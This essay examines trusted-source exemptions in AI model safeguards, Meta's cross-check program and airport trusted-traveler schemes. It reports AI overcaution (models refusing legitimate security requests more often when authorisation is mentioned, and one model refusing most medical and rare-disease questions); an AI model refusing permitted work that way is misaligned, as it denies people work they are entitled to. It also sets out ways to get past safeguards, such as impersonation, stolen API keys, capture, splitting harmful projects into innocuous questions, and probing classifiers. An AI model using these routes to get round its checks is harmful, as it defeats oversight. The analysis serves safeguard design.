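# Exemptions for trusted sources in AI classifiers, and how adversaries exploit them

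## How source exemptions work and how they fail

Online services keep out harmful material with classifiers, which are automated systems that score content or requests and then block, flag or pass them. Email providers use them against spam, social networks against hate speech and fraud, and AI developers against requests for help with hacking or weapons. Classifiers also stop some people who have done nothing wrong. To spare the sources they trust, operators write source exemptions, which are rules that apply lighter checks to everything a source sends because of who it is. The source may be a verified account, a vetted professional, a newspaper or a government. Anyone who holds, steals or controls that source's status also gets the lighter checks.

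### Two people, one request

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get around the limit on login attempts at a particular website. The person could be a penetration tester, hired by the site's owner to attack the site and report its weaknesses, or a criminal with a list of stolen passwords. If both use the same words, a classifier that sees only the text will give them the same answer, so it must either block the tester along with the criminal or let both through. Training a better classifier doesn't solve this, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two people.

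*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives an example from biology. Asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise is dual-use, meaning that the answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, and whether answering does harm depends on who asked and why. Wybitul adds that an attacker can break an openly harmful project into a series of such questions, each of which looks ordinary. Anthropic made a similar distinction when it described the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. It put password attacks and penetration testing in a "high-risk dual use" group, where the question that separates legitimate from harmful use is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Anthropic planned to block the whole group until it had better ways to give access only to people it knew to be acting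 in good faith.

A model can also give a partial answer instead of refusing or fully complying. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), which compares eight models on cybersecurity requests, has a separate category for "bounded" answers, which stay useful but leave out the operational part. For the question about login limits, a bounded answer steers the user towards ways of testing that do not evade the site's defences. This is often sensible, but a tester who needs to find out whether an evasive attack would work still does not get the help she asked for, and the criminal may learn something he can use.

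A security tester who tells a model that she is authorised may be refused more often. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three language models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. They refused 21.8% of the prompts in which the student mentioned being authorised, against 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the mention, refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Newer models may behave differently. Campbell and colleagues suggest that mentioning authorisation may prompt refusals because people who want to trick a model also say that they are security researchers. Some suspicion of the claim is reasonable, since anyone can make it.

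The tester needs evidence that the criminal cannot produce by typing. This evidence is a credential, such as a badge, certificate, account status or key, that marks a source as trusted. The issuer vets sources and grants credentials, and the holder is the person or organisation that receives one. In Wybitul's proposal, a user would show identity documents to reach moderately risky biology and a biosafety certificate to reach the riskiest, and the system would check the credential and the content together.

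### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A classifier usually produces a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system acts. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for people learning machine learning, uses the example of a spam filter that gives one email a score of 0.99, meaning a 99% chance of spam, and another a score of 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter treats both as spam. At 0.95, it catches only the first. If the email that scored 0.51 was legitimate, the 0.5 threshold caused a false positive, or over-blocking. If it was spam, the 0.95 threshold caused a false negative, which here means missed harm. Raising the threshold generally reduces over-blocking and increases missed harm. But no threshold can separate a tester from a criminal who sends an identical request, because both requests get the same score.

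Where to put the threshold depends on which error does more harm. Anthropic blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made the band wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It chose a wide margin for the later Fable 5.1 as well, citing the model's greater skill at hacking, although the newer safeguards blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs a program called cross-check that gives selected accounts and posts extra review. In December 2022 the Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review its content decisions, published its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*. According to the opinion, Meta preferred leaving some rule-breaking posts up to removing permissible ones by mistake, partly because of how censorship looks. The Board also noted that Meta was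 making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes daily.

Over-blocking affects some users more than others, especially those whose ordinary work resembles the harm being blocked. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, including both correct and mistaken triggers. But according to SC Media, the head of an offensive-security research team at IBM complained that the model rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. In medicine, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* that Fable 5 refused 17.4% of questions in MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 99.4% of the cases in RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis. Three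 other models refused almost none.

Retraining a classifier can remove many mistaken blocks without exempting doctors or anyone else. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. It then rewrote the rules from which the classifier learns and retrained it, which cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in its own tests. The retrained classifier still blocks dual-use work such as virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic intends to give trusted researchers access for that work. An operator who grants exemptions before trying retraining takes on all the risks of credentials to fix errors that retraining would have fixed for everyone.

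### What an exemption can change

The simplest exemption lets a source skip the classifier. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a plan to let some customers with a legitimate business need use models without the real-time classifiers that otherwise block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff vet each customer manually.

An operator can also keep the classifier running but raise its threshold for sources on an allowlist, the list of exempt sources. Suppose Google's spam filter used a threshold of 0.95 for listed senders and 0.5 for everyone else. An email that scored 0.51 would reach the inbox only if it came from a listed sender, while one that scored 0.99 would go to the spam folder no matter who sent it. If an attacker took over a listed account, the filter would still catch any spam that scored above 0.95.

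Other exemptions lift only some categories of check. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 alongside Fable 5. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 is for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers and comes "with the safeguards lifted in some areas". Meta has used what it calls technical corrections, each of which stops enforcement against one account for one type of violation, such as spam or impersonation. These narrow exemptions can accumulate. Meta admitted to the Oversight Board that separate teams had applied different corrections to the same account until it was exempt from many of the usual enforcement actions, though nobody had decided to exempt it so broadly.

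When an operator uses several levels of checking, each level is called a trust tier, and the operator assigns sources to tiers based on how thoroughly it has vetted them. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests vetting that ranges from basic registration to the full identity checks that banks perform on customers.

Meta's cross-check system protects listed accounts by delaying enforcement. When Meta's systems or reviewers flag a post from one of these accounts, the company leaves it up and sends it to further human reviewers. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* says that listed accounts are subject to the same rules as everyone else and that reviewers remove posts that break them. But the Oversight Board found that a decision took more than five days on average, and Meta says most people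 see a post while it is fresh. A delay that long almost fully exempts a post that does its harm on the first day. In 2021, Meta introduced a second queue alongside the lists, and by early 2022 it had opened this queue to posts from any account. Meta selects these posts using factors such as the topic and the likelihood of a mistake. The sensitivity of the account is still one of the factors, so this queue is only partly a source exemption.

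All of these arrangements loosen the checks on what a source itself publishes or asks for. Operators also loosen the checks on what a source reports about others, by reviewing its complaints first or acting on them with fewer questions. Abusing an exemption from scrutiny lets harmful material through, but someone who abuses a reporting privilege can get a third party's legitimate post or account removed, perhaps without the third party learning who complained. A reporting privilege can also override an exemption. Meta told the Oversight Board that specialised teams may act on a government's removal request immediately, even against an account on the cross-check lists. A journalist whom Meta has listed for protection can therefore lose that protection when the ministry she writes about requests a removal.

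### Badges, certificates, flaggers and state media

A verification badge is a mark a platform shows beside an account's name. Platforms first gave badges to well-known people and organisations whose identity they had confirmed, and several now also sell them by subscription. A badge therefore proves different things depending on the platform and the year.

A certificate authority is an organisation that checks who controls a website's domain and signs a digital certificate confirming it. Browsers come with a list of trusted authorities and accept a certificate from any of them for almost any site, so one careless authority can endanger sites that never dealt with it.

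A trusted flagger is an organisation whose reports of illegal or rule-breaking content a platform handles first, either because the law requires it or because the platform chooses to. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to prioritise reports from flaggers approved by a national regulator. Meta's Trusted Partner program is voluntary, and partners' reports have sometimes not received priority in practice. *Safety at Stake* (2023), a study by Internews, a media-support organisation that had itself joined the program, includes one partner's account of replies that took five months.

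State-affiliated media are outlets whose editorial decisions a government controls or strongly influences, through ownership, funding or appointments. Public funding alone does not make an outlet state-affiliated, since some publicly funded broadcasters have legal guarantees of independence. State-affiliated outlets are difficult for platforms to handle because they may look like any other established news organisation and qualify for the same lighter checks.

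### Four ways in

Wybitul argues that an exemption need not reduce safety if the operator asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused. Legitimate users can then go through verification or accept the refusal as before, and strict verification will deter the overwhelming majority of attackers. The argument depends on that deterrence, because the exemption lets an attacker get past the verification instead of the classifier, and he will presumably try whichever is easier.

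Three safeguards make it harder for an adversary to exploit an exemption. Vetting establishes that an applicant qualifies. Binding ties the credential to its holder so that nobody else can use it. Monitoring tracks what the exempt source does afterwards and can lead to revocation, the withdrawal of a credential before it expires.

Impersonation defeats vetting by obtaining a credential in the name of someone who qualifies. For example, a fraudster could register a company under nearly the same name as a real security firm, submit the firm's staff list as his own, and receive access to a model with reduced safeguards. Binding doesn't help here, because it ties the credential to the fraudster.

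In a takeover, an attacker uses a credential that the issuer properly granted to someone else. For example, a newspaper reporter types her password into a fake login page, and the thief uses her verified account to advertise a fraudulent investment. The issuer vetted her correctly, but the binding between her and the account failed. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report considers both routes: an attacker might win approval as a trusted customer, or might steal such a customer's API key, the secret string that identifies the customer's software. The company's defenses were vetting, security requirements for exempt customers, monitoring of their use, and a watch on black markets for leaked keys. It judged that an attacker was unlikely to succeed by either route. It based that judgement on the design of these defenses, since participants in the report's trials attacked the classifiers but not the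 vetting.

Capture is a slower method, in which someone gains influence over a genuine holder or issuer and uses the credential for their own purposes. For example, a ministry might become the main funder of a charity with trusted-flagger status, and the charity's reports might then begin to concentrate on the ministry's critics. The original vetting doesn't catch this because its findings were true at the time, and login checks don't catch it because the right people are still using the right passwords. A holder can also be captured against its will, as when a government orders a company to hand over its access. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, its scheme for security professionals, may reject an organisation on grounds that include the risk that the model's capabilities will end up with someone else or that an outsider will force the holder to share them. When the captured body is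 an issuer, the damage extends to every credential it grants from then on.

Insider misuse is harmful use of a credential by the holder who properly obtained it. For example, a licensed penetration tester might use her vetted account to break into the network of the employer who dismissed her. The issuer verified her identity and profession correctly, and binding worked as intended, so only monitoring can catch her. That is difficult because the commands she types may be the same ones she types at work. Anthropic's program keeps its full usage policy in force for approved users and by default requires them to let the company retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

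## Working out whether an exemption is worth the risk

An exemption spares legitimate users some wrong blocks but lets some additional harm through. An operator can roughly estimate both effects. The hardest thing to estimate is how attackers will respond once they know the exemption exists.

### Why a trusted source can have a higher threshold

Suppose a classifier has scored a request, and the operator estimates the chance that it is harmful at p. Let B be the damage to the user from a wrong block (blocking a legitimate request), and M the damage from a miss (passing a harmful one). Blocking does (1 − p) × B of damage on average and passing does p × M, so the operator should block when p/(1 − p) is greater than B/M. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for two-way decisions in general, and points out that it can be right to act as if the less likely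 possibility were true. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. If a miss does as much damage as 1,000 wrong blocks, the operator should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

That chance depends on the source as well as on the request. The prior odds of harm are the ratio of harmful to legitimate requests from sources of that kind, before anyone looks at this particular request. The likelihood ratio measures the evidence in the request itself: how many times more common such evidence is among harmful requests than among legitimate ones. By Bayes' rule, the product of the two is p/(1 − p), so the operator should block when

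> likelihood ratio × prior odds of harm > cost of a wrong block ÷ cost of a miss

Suppose one in 1,000 sensitive requests from the general public is harmful, against one in 100,000 from a tier of vetted professionals, and a miss is still as bad as 1,000 wrong blocks. The operator should block a request from the public once the likelihood ratio passes 1, meaning as soon as the evidence points towards harm at all, but should block one from a professional only once the ratio passes 100. The whole case for trust tiers rests on this difference in the prior probability of harm. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* makes a similar point when it suggests that refusal policies might weigh how often people use a capability for attack relative to defence, and not only how often they use it for defence.

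Elkan also shows how to correct a classifier's score when the prior changes. Suppose half the mail in the training data for Google's example filter was spam. If the email it scored at 0.51 came from a sender whose mail is spam only once in 10,000 messages, the chance of it being spam would be about 0.01%. An email that scored 0.99 would come down to about 1%. But the correction holds only if the two populations differ only in their priors, so that the listed sender's rare spam looks like everyone else's. A thief who takes over the account can read the owner's old messages and imitate them, which changes the likelihood ratio too.

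### Attackers change the prior

A hypothetical tier has 10,000 security professionals who each send 20 legitimate but sensitive requests a month, or 200,000 in total. That size is realistic, since *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that OpenAI was scaling its Trusted Access for Cyber program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The operator assumes that one request in 100,000 is harmful, or two a month.

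Now suppose five impostors get in and each sends 20 harmful requests a month. The tier then produces 102 harmful requests a month instead of two, or roughly one in every 2,000 requests. With the same costs as before, the operator should block when the likelihood ratio passes 2, but its threshold is still set at 100. The tier deserves almost the same threshold as the general public, even though 99.95% of its holders are who they say they are. If each impostor sends only one harmful request, the total is seven and the right threshold is about 29. The operator therefore needs to estimate the share of requests that are harmful. The number of bad accounts is a poor substitute when each account can send as many requests as it likes.

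Whether impostors come depends on how their chances compare with the ordinary route. Suppose the ordinary classifier catches 95% of harmful attempts and the lighter checks in the exempt tier catch 20%. An attacker succeeds 5% of the time by the ordinary route. By the exempt route he must first pass vetting, and if a share q of impostors do, he succeeds with probability 0.80 × q. The exempt route is better for him when

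> q > 0.05 ÷ 0.80 = 6.25%

Vetting that stops nine in ten impostors is therefore too weak for this tier, because it leaves q at 10%. The same calculation applies to theft, with q as the chance that an attacker manages to steal a credential.

Improving the ordinary classifier makes the vetting problem harder. If the classifier catches 99% of attempts and the exempt tier stays the same, the break-even rate falls to 1.25%. An operator that strengthens its general safeguards but not its vetting may therefore attract impostors who had not bothered to apply before. Stronger checks inside the tier help. With the ordinary classifier at its original catch rate, catching 60% of attempts inside the tier instead of 20% raises the break-even rate to 12.5%, though stronger checks will presumably also block more professionals.

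### Costs and repeated attempts

Applying for an exemption usually takes more effort than opening an ordinary account, and this deters petty fraudsters far more than well-funded groups. Suppose a success is worth $10,000 to the attacker, and forging the papers for an application costs $500 more than an ordinary attempt. The extra cost is 5% of the value of a success, so the exempt route must succeed 10% of the time instead of 5% to be as profitable as the ordinary one, and the break-even rate doubles from 6.25% to 12.5%. If a success is worth $1 million, the same $500 raises the break-even rate only from 6.25% to 6.31%.

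An attacker who spreads a fixed cost over several accounts pays less for each one. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, study defences that require a resource, such as a phone number, for every new identity. If the resource costs K and can support m identities, and each identity costs a further c, then an attacker who uses the resource fully pays K/m + c per identity instead of K + c. At published prices for phone verification, estimates that assumed a separate number for every account overstated the attacker's cost by 1.6 to 4.3 times. Accounts can share a vetted company in the same way. If a convincing shell company costs $4,000 to set up and each named employee costs $200, one account costs $4,200, but ten cost $600 each. Maleki and colleagues show that a low enough cap on sharing removes the saving without raising the price for a participant who needs only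 one identity. However, a cap on accounts per company would also restrict a genuine security firm that employs 200 testers.

The attacker can also retry on either route. If ordinary attempts succeed independently 5% of the time, ten of them give him a 40% chance of at least one success. With a credential, two requests give him a 96% chance. One application followed by two requests is therefore better than ten ordinary attempts only if q is above about 42%. So if accounts are easy to replace and bans are slow, few attackers will bother with the exempt tier, but only because the ordinary classifier gives so little protection. Even with a q of 2%, ten applications under different names have an 18% chance of producing a credential, provided that a failed application does not help the operator recognise the next.

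Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker who finds a wording that works will use it again. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) deal with this by counting the attacker's time instead of his attempts. In their model, someone who needs ten days of help from an AI system and spends another thirty evading its safeguards has the same chance of success after forty days as he would have had after ten without them. Some attackers give up sooner, and the model includes an estimate of how many, based on a distribution of how long people are willing to persist. Bans add time because identity checks make opening a new account slower. A credential changes the calculation, since the attacker goes through vetting once and can then send many requests with little further evasion. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly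 uncertain parameters, but it is a more natural way to think about a determined attacker than a fixed success rate.

Clymer and colleagues also propose hiring a separate red team whose only job is to try to get past the identity checks. An operator could use the results to estimate q. If 47 test applications all fail, the operator can be about 95% confident that q is below 6.25%, assuming the testers are as good as real impostors. They may not be, because they can't lawfully buy stolen identity documents. Clymer and colleagues would have experts adjust the results for methods the red team can't use.

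### Ten thousand professionals and fifty attackers

The 10,000 professionals in the earlier example make 200,000 requests a month. The ordinary classifier wrongly blocks 30% of these, or 60,000. In the exempt tier the rate is 3%, or 6,000, so the exemption prevents 54,000 wrong blocks. Fifty attackers make one attempt each. Without the tier, 5% succeed, for an expected 2.5 successes. With the tier, all fifty apply. If q is 10%, five get in and 80% of those succeed, for an expected four successes. The exemption therefore prevents 36,000 wrong blocks for each of the 1.5 extra successes.

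This assumes that a rejected attacker gives up. If he can return to the ordinary route, applying takes only some effort, and any q above zero improves his chances. The 45 rejected attackers then add 2.25 successes, for a total of 6.25. The number of extra successes rises to 3.75, and the operator gets 14,400 spared blocks for each extra success.

| Impostors who pass vetting | Extra successes if rejected attackers give up | Blocks spared per extra success | Extra successes if they return to the ordinary route | Blocks spared per extra success |
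|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | no cost in successes | 0.75 | 72,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 36,000 | 3.75 | 14,400 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 7,200 | 9.4 | 5,760 |
| 50% | 17.5 | 3,090 | 18.75 | 2,880 |

Whether preventing 36,000 wrong blocks justifies allowing one successful attack depends on how much damage the attack does. If a wrong block wastes ten minutes of a professional's time, worth perhaps $10, then 36,000 of them cost $360,000, and the tier is worthwhile as long as the average successful attack does less damage than that. Stealing passwords from a small shop's website probably does less. Help towards a dangerous pathogen could do more damage than any saving in researchers' time could justify. The $10 estimate may be too low for security work, where a blocked request can leave a vulnerability unpatched.

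The size of the tier affects the answer about as much. With 1,000 professionals instead of 10,000 and the same fifty attackers, the exemption prevents only 3,600 blocks per extra success at a q of 10%. A small tier for a rare specialism can therefore not be worth the risk, even when its applicants get the same vetting as those in a large one. The amount of over-blocking also matters. If retraining removes 85% of the wrong blocks for everyone, about the same reduction Anthropic made in its biology interventions, the ordinary rate falls from 30% to 4.5%. The exemption then prevents 3,000 blocks, or 2,000 per extra success. An operator needs to measure this rate on its own system because models differ so much. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused every dual-use biology prompt, while GLM-5, a Chinese model, refused about 8% outright.

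The number of harmful requests per credential can reverse the result by itself. Suppose each attacker makes 20 attempts, matching the number of legitimate requests each professional makes, and rejected attackers return to the ordinary route. The five impostors now add 75 successful attempts, and the operator avoids 720 wrong blocks for each added success. If one success does as much harm as 1,000 wrong blocks, the tier does more harm than good, whereas with one attempt per attacker its benefits far outweighed its harms.

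### Trusted travelers

Researchers have modeled this problem longest in airport security, because airports have to decide which passengers to search thoroughly. In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) studied CAPS, a US system that scored passengers based on their ticket purchases and selected those with the highest scores for a closer search. A passenger whom CAPS did not flag was in effect in a trusted tier, without having applied to join it.

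In one model of airport screening, the airport can search 8% of passengers thoroughly. A thorough search catches an armed terrorist 75% of the time, and basic screening catches him 25% of the time. If the airport picks all 8% at random, it catches 29% of terrorists. Under the Computer-Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), it picks 6% of passengers by risk score and 2% at random. This catches more terrorists than random search only if the score flags more than 6% of them.

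That standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because passengers can tell when security staff have singled them out. A terrorist group can send its members on ordinary flights, unarmed, and then choose its attackers from those CAPS doesn't flag. If repeated flights show that a member's score never gets him flagged, the airport catches him only 26% of the time. Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated 7,000 attacks for each of several assumptions about how well the score separated terrorists from other people. After about four unflagged flights, CAPS did worse than random search, and making the score more accurate barely changed this. An attacker gains from any tier whose members he can easily identify, even if the operator chose them well on average.

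*How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* (Martonosi and Barnett, 2006) replied that a test flight can also discourage an attack. In its example, a lone terrorist will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%. The system has a 60% chance of sending him to a search that catches 85% of attackers, and otherwise sends him to one that catches 20%. Without a test flight, he expects to succeed 41% of the time, so he attacks. After a test flight, he knows which search he will face and gives up if it is the thorough one, so his overall chance of success falls to 32%. Martonosi and Barnett also doubt that a terrorist group has an unlimited supply of members whom the authorities can't connect to one another.

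Their reply is weaker for software, because an attacker whose account is flagged can open another, while the lone terrorist gives up because he can't become someone else. Martonosi and Barnett do agree with Chakrabarti and Strauss on the value of basic screening, which everyone undergoes. For small changes, adding a percentage point to its detection rate stops more attacks than adding a point to either the accuracy of the profile or the advantage of the thorough search. In Chakrabarti and Strauss's model, raising basic detection from 25% to 40% raises the random system's catch rate from 29% to 43%. The equivalent for an AI developer or a platform is a check that stays on in every tier, including the exempt one.

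In *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program*, a RAND working paper, Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette (2011) modelled a program that passengers apply to join for lighter screening. The US later introduced such a program, Pre-Check, which the Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening* describes as a way to speed up low-risk passengers. The model keeps total screening effort fixed, so any effort removed from trusted travelers goes into searching everyone else, with diminishing returns. If screening catches 60% of attackers at first, half the passengers are trusted, and the airport halves its effort on them, detection falls to 37% in the trusted line and rises to 75% in the other.

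Jackson and colleagues considered three ways to exploit the program: attackers join it, attackers trick or force a trusted traveler into carrying a weapon, or a trusted traveler becomes a terrorist after joining. Because of the second risk, they never let screening in the trusted line fall below 25% of its original level, a floor they admit is arbitrary. They assumed that 100 attackers a year try to get through airport screening that catches 80% of them, so 20 get through without a program. The table shows how many get through when half of all travelers apply and the airport chooses the best possible cut in screening.

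| Attackers who apply | Background check rejects 70% of attackers and 20% of innocent applicants | Background check rejects 90% of attackers and 10% of innocent applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| 25% | 13.3 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 10.4 |
| All | 19.6 | 13.3 |

A trusted tier can raise security for everyone even when some attackers get into it. This happens when many ordinary people join, when few attackers apply or the check rejects nearly all who do, and when the general screening still has room to improve. If only 10% of travelers apply, the weaker check gives no benefit once a quarter of the attackers apply too, because the airport saves too little screening effort on the few members to improve the other line.

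The figures in the table make the program look somewhat better than it would be in practice, because the best cut depends on how many attackers apply, which no airport knows. If all of them apply and the check rejects 70%, the best cut is only about a sixth. By the same formula, the full 75% cut would let about 26 attackers through, six more than with no program. Jackson and colleagues advise governments to look for conditions in which every permitted cut beats having no program, instead of seeking the ideal cut. When many attackers apply, this can require a check that rejects more than 95% of them. Making it dangerous for attackers to apply also helps. In the model, rejected attackers join the ordinary line, but Jackson and colleagues expect that in-person interviews and a real prospect of arrest would keep some from applying.

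### Where software differs from an airport

The security gain in the RAND model comes entirely from moving screening effort from trusted people to everyone else, and a classifier has little effort to move. Skipping it for one user saves little computing, and running it twice on another user's request would add little security. Human reviewers are scarce, so an operator that stops sending them professionals' requests can use their time elsewhere. The operator can also tighten the threshold for ordinary users slightly. Suppose 1,000 of a million public requests are harmful, and none of the harmful ones are among the 200,000 that professionals send. Moving professionals to their own tier raises the harmful share of the remaining requests from one in 1,000 to one in 800, so the operator can justify blocking on slightly weaker evidence. This gain is small compared with the RAND model's best cases,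 where successful attacks fall by half. Most software exemptions are therefore worth the risk only if they prevent enough wrong blocks.

Residual screening is also weaker for dual-use requests. A trusted traveler's bag can still go through an X-ray machine, which can detect a bomb whoever is carrying it. A request to test a website's login limits contains nothing equivalent for the lighter checks to find. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models handle dangerous biology requests, lists obstacles to tiers for verified researchers, including spoofing, credential sharing, and the difficulty of verifying intent as well as identity. A traveler with biometric identification has to turn up in person, but ten people can use a copied API key at once.

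Testing the system is also far less risky online. Chakrabarti and Strauss note that a terrorist can't easily find out whether a scanner detects explosives, because he would have to bring some and risk arrest. Someone who wants to know what a classifier blocks can send it a harmful request, and if the classifier blocks it, he usually loses no more than an account.

Software does have one clear advantage in that the operator can keep records and withdraw access. In the example with 20 attempts per attacker, the tier prevented 720 wrong blocks for each extra success. If the operator revoked each impostor's credential after one request, so that the other 19 had to go by the ordinary route, the figure would be 14,400. To match that improvement through vetting alone, the operator would have to cut the share of impostors who pass from 10% to 0.5%.

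## Choosing what an exemption switches off

The calculations so far used a single number for an exempt tier's lighter checks, the share of harmful attempts they still catch. That share depends on what the operator switches off. Meta's cross-check program shows these choices in unusual detail because the Wall Street Journal published internal documents about it in 2021, supplied by former employee Frances Haugen. The Oversight Board then asked Meta 74 questions, and Meta answered 58 of them in full.

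### What happened to a flagged post

Meta made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, with far too many mistakes for people to recheck every decision, so it had to choose which ones to check. When a classifier or a reviewer flagged a post in 2022, Meta's software first looked for a technical correction covering that account and type of violation, and cancelled the enforcement if it found one. This happened about a thousand times a day, few enough that the Oversight Board thought Meta could audit every case.

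If no correction applied, the software checked whether the account was on a list for what Meta then called Early Response Secondary Review. A post from a listed account went to a regional team that knew the local language and context. If that team agreed that the post broke the rules, it still stayed up while a more specialised group, the Early Response Team, reviewed it. Only the Early Response Team could order the post's removal, and it could first consult policy, legal and communications staff or pass the decision to the company's senior leadership. Counting the original flag, a post could go through five reviews.

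The process ended as soon as one reviewer found no violation, and the post stayed up. Each added review therefore gave a harmful post another chance to stay up. If reviewers mistakenly clear one harmful post in ten, and their mistakes are independent, two reviews leave 19% of harmful posts up permanently and four leave 34%.

The Early Response Team could also leave up a post that broke the rules, either because it was newsworthy or because it violated the wording of a rule but not its purpose. Only about 0.01% of the content that Meta flagged reached reviewers with this discretion through cross-check. Meta said that the same policies applied to everyone. The Board called this misleading because so few users reached a reviewer who could apply all of those policies.

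Posts from unlisted accounts could enter General Secondary Review, a queue that Meta had opened to everyone. An algorithm ranked these posts, partly by predicted audience, but reviewers had to handle posts from listed accounts first. If no one reviewed a ranked post within two to four days, it left the queue and Meta carried out its original decision. So when Meta had too few reviewers, it left listed accounts' posts up while taking other people's posts down.

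### Who was on the lists

Accounts eligible for Meta's list included those of governments, media organisations and businesses, as well as accounts it had often penalised by mistake. Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to get involved if it made an error, and gave the highest sensitivity rating to accounts whose complaints might reach the chief executive or chief operating officer. According to the Oversight Board, a business could qualify because of the money it spent or generated on Meta's apps. A dedicated team enrolled all eligible government officials, but Meta had no comparable system for finding journalists and human rights defenders, so their listing depended on the judgement of individual staff. One employee could add an account without anyone else's approval.

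The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but accounted for 42% of the content that Meta reviewed from listed accounts. Average revenue per person there was about 12 times as high as in Asia-Pacific.

These criteria identify accounts for which a wrong block does a lot of damage, at least to Meta. But a trust tier is justified only if its members are also less likely to cause harm, and an advertising budget is poor evidence of that. The Board saw no indication that Meta considered an account's past violations when it drew up the lists. A large following also makes a missed violation more harmful, because more people see the post.

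The overturn rate, the share of flagged posts that cross-check reviewers cleared, is the best available evidence on whether the lists covered the right accounts. For listed accounts, it ranged from 30% to 90% over about a year. For posts the algorithm selected, it was about 80% in early 2022 and 70% that spring. The algorithm seems to have found mistaken flags more consistently than the lists did, yet posts from listed accounts got priority for review. A high overturn rate doesn't necessarily mean the flags were mistaken, because reviewers who are afraid of offending a celebrity will clear more posts. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

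### Five days of visibility

Meta's internal target for the regional team's review was between 12 and 120 hours, depending on severity. Final decisions took just over five days on average overall, but about 12 days for content from the United States and about 17 for content from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days.

In one case the Journal reported, this delay kept a video up for over a day. Neymar, a Brazilian footballer with more than 100 million followers, had posted intimate images of another person without that person's consent, and an internal review counted 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram. Meta blamed a backlog, but even its fastest target, 12 hours, would probably have let millions of people see the video. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had only removed the content, although the normal penalty was to disable the account. It later announced a deal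 for Neymar to stream games exclusively on Facebook.

Some employees had objected to the program well before the details became public. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes the Journal's account of a confidential 2019 review, which called the favouritism "not publicly defensible" and warned that "these people can violate our standards without any consequences." The Journal also reported that listed users had 24 hours to avoid a penalty by editing or deleting a rule-breaking post.

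### Meta's defence and its reforms

Meta's head of global affairs defended the program in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (Clegg, 2021). He argued that some decisions need a second look because they require more context or because a mistake would affect many people, citing journalists reporting from conflict zones as an example. The Oversight Board had reversed mistaken removals of a news outlet's post about the Taliban and a post about breast cancer symptoms. The Board accepted that Meta could keep lists but objected mainly to who was on them and to what stayed visible during review.

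In March 2023 Meta responded to the Board's 32 recommendations. According to Clegg's updated post, it accepted 11 in full and 15 in part, was still assessing one, and refused five. It agreed to clear its backlog, not to apply technical corrections to the most severe violations, and, where possible, to separate accounts listed for business reasons from those listed for human rights reasons. It would not automatically delist accounts that kept breaking the rules, because it believed a mistake about such an account could still do serious damage. Instead, it would audit an account sooner after a violation.

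Three of the refusals concerned secrecy. The Board wanted Meta to publicly mark listed politicians, businesses and media, to tell people who reported a marked account that special procedures applied, and to let users apply for listing. Meta replied that marks would show attackers which accounts to target and that open applications would attract people trying to game the system. This concern is reasonable, but the Board pointed out that many users already assume famous accounts are listed, and it recommended stronger account security for listed users. Secrecy probably protects a little-known activist more than a footballer, and the Board would have let activists stay unmarked.

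Meta also refused to publish how many views rule-breaking posts received while awaiting review. It considered it enough that it already reported prevalence, the share of all views on the platform that go to rule-breaking content. But a video with 56 million views barely changes a percentage calculated over everything billions of people view, so outsiders can't use prevalence to judge the harm cross-check causes.

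The Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* says Meta cut its "enforcement exemption list", a list of technical corrections, by 55% in 2023. The cut did not apply to the much better-known cross-check lists, whose members kept their delay before enforcement. The more important change for those members was that Meta cleared the backlog and, for 90% of cases, cut resolution time by 96% between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. A cut of that size would turn five days into about five hours. The 96% figure leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, which may well include the most contentious posts.

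### The lists since 2023

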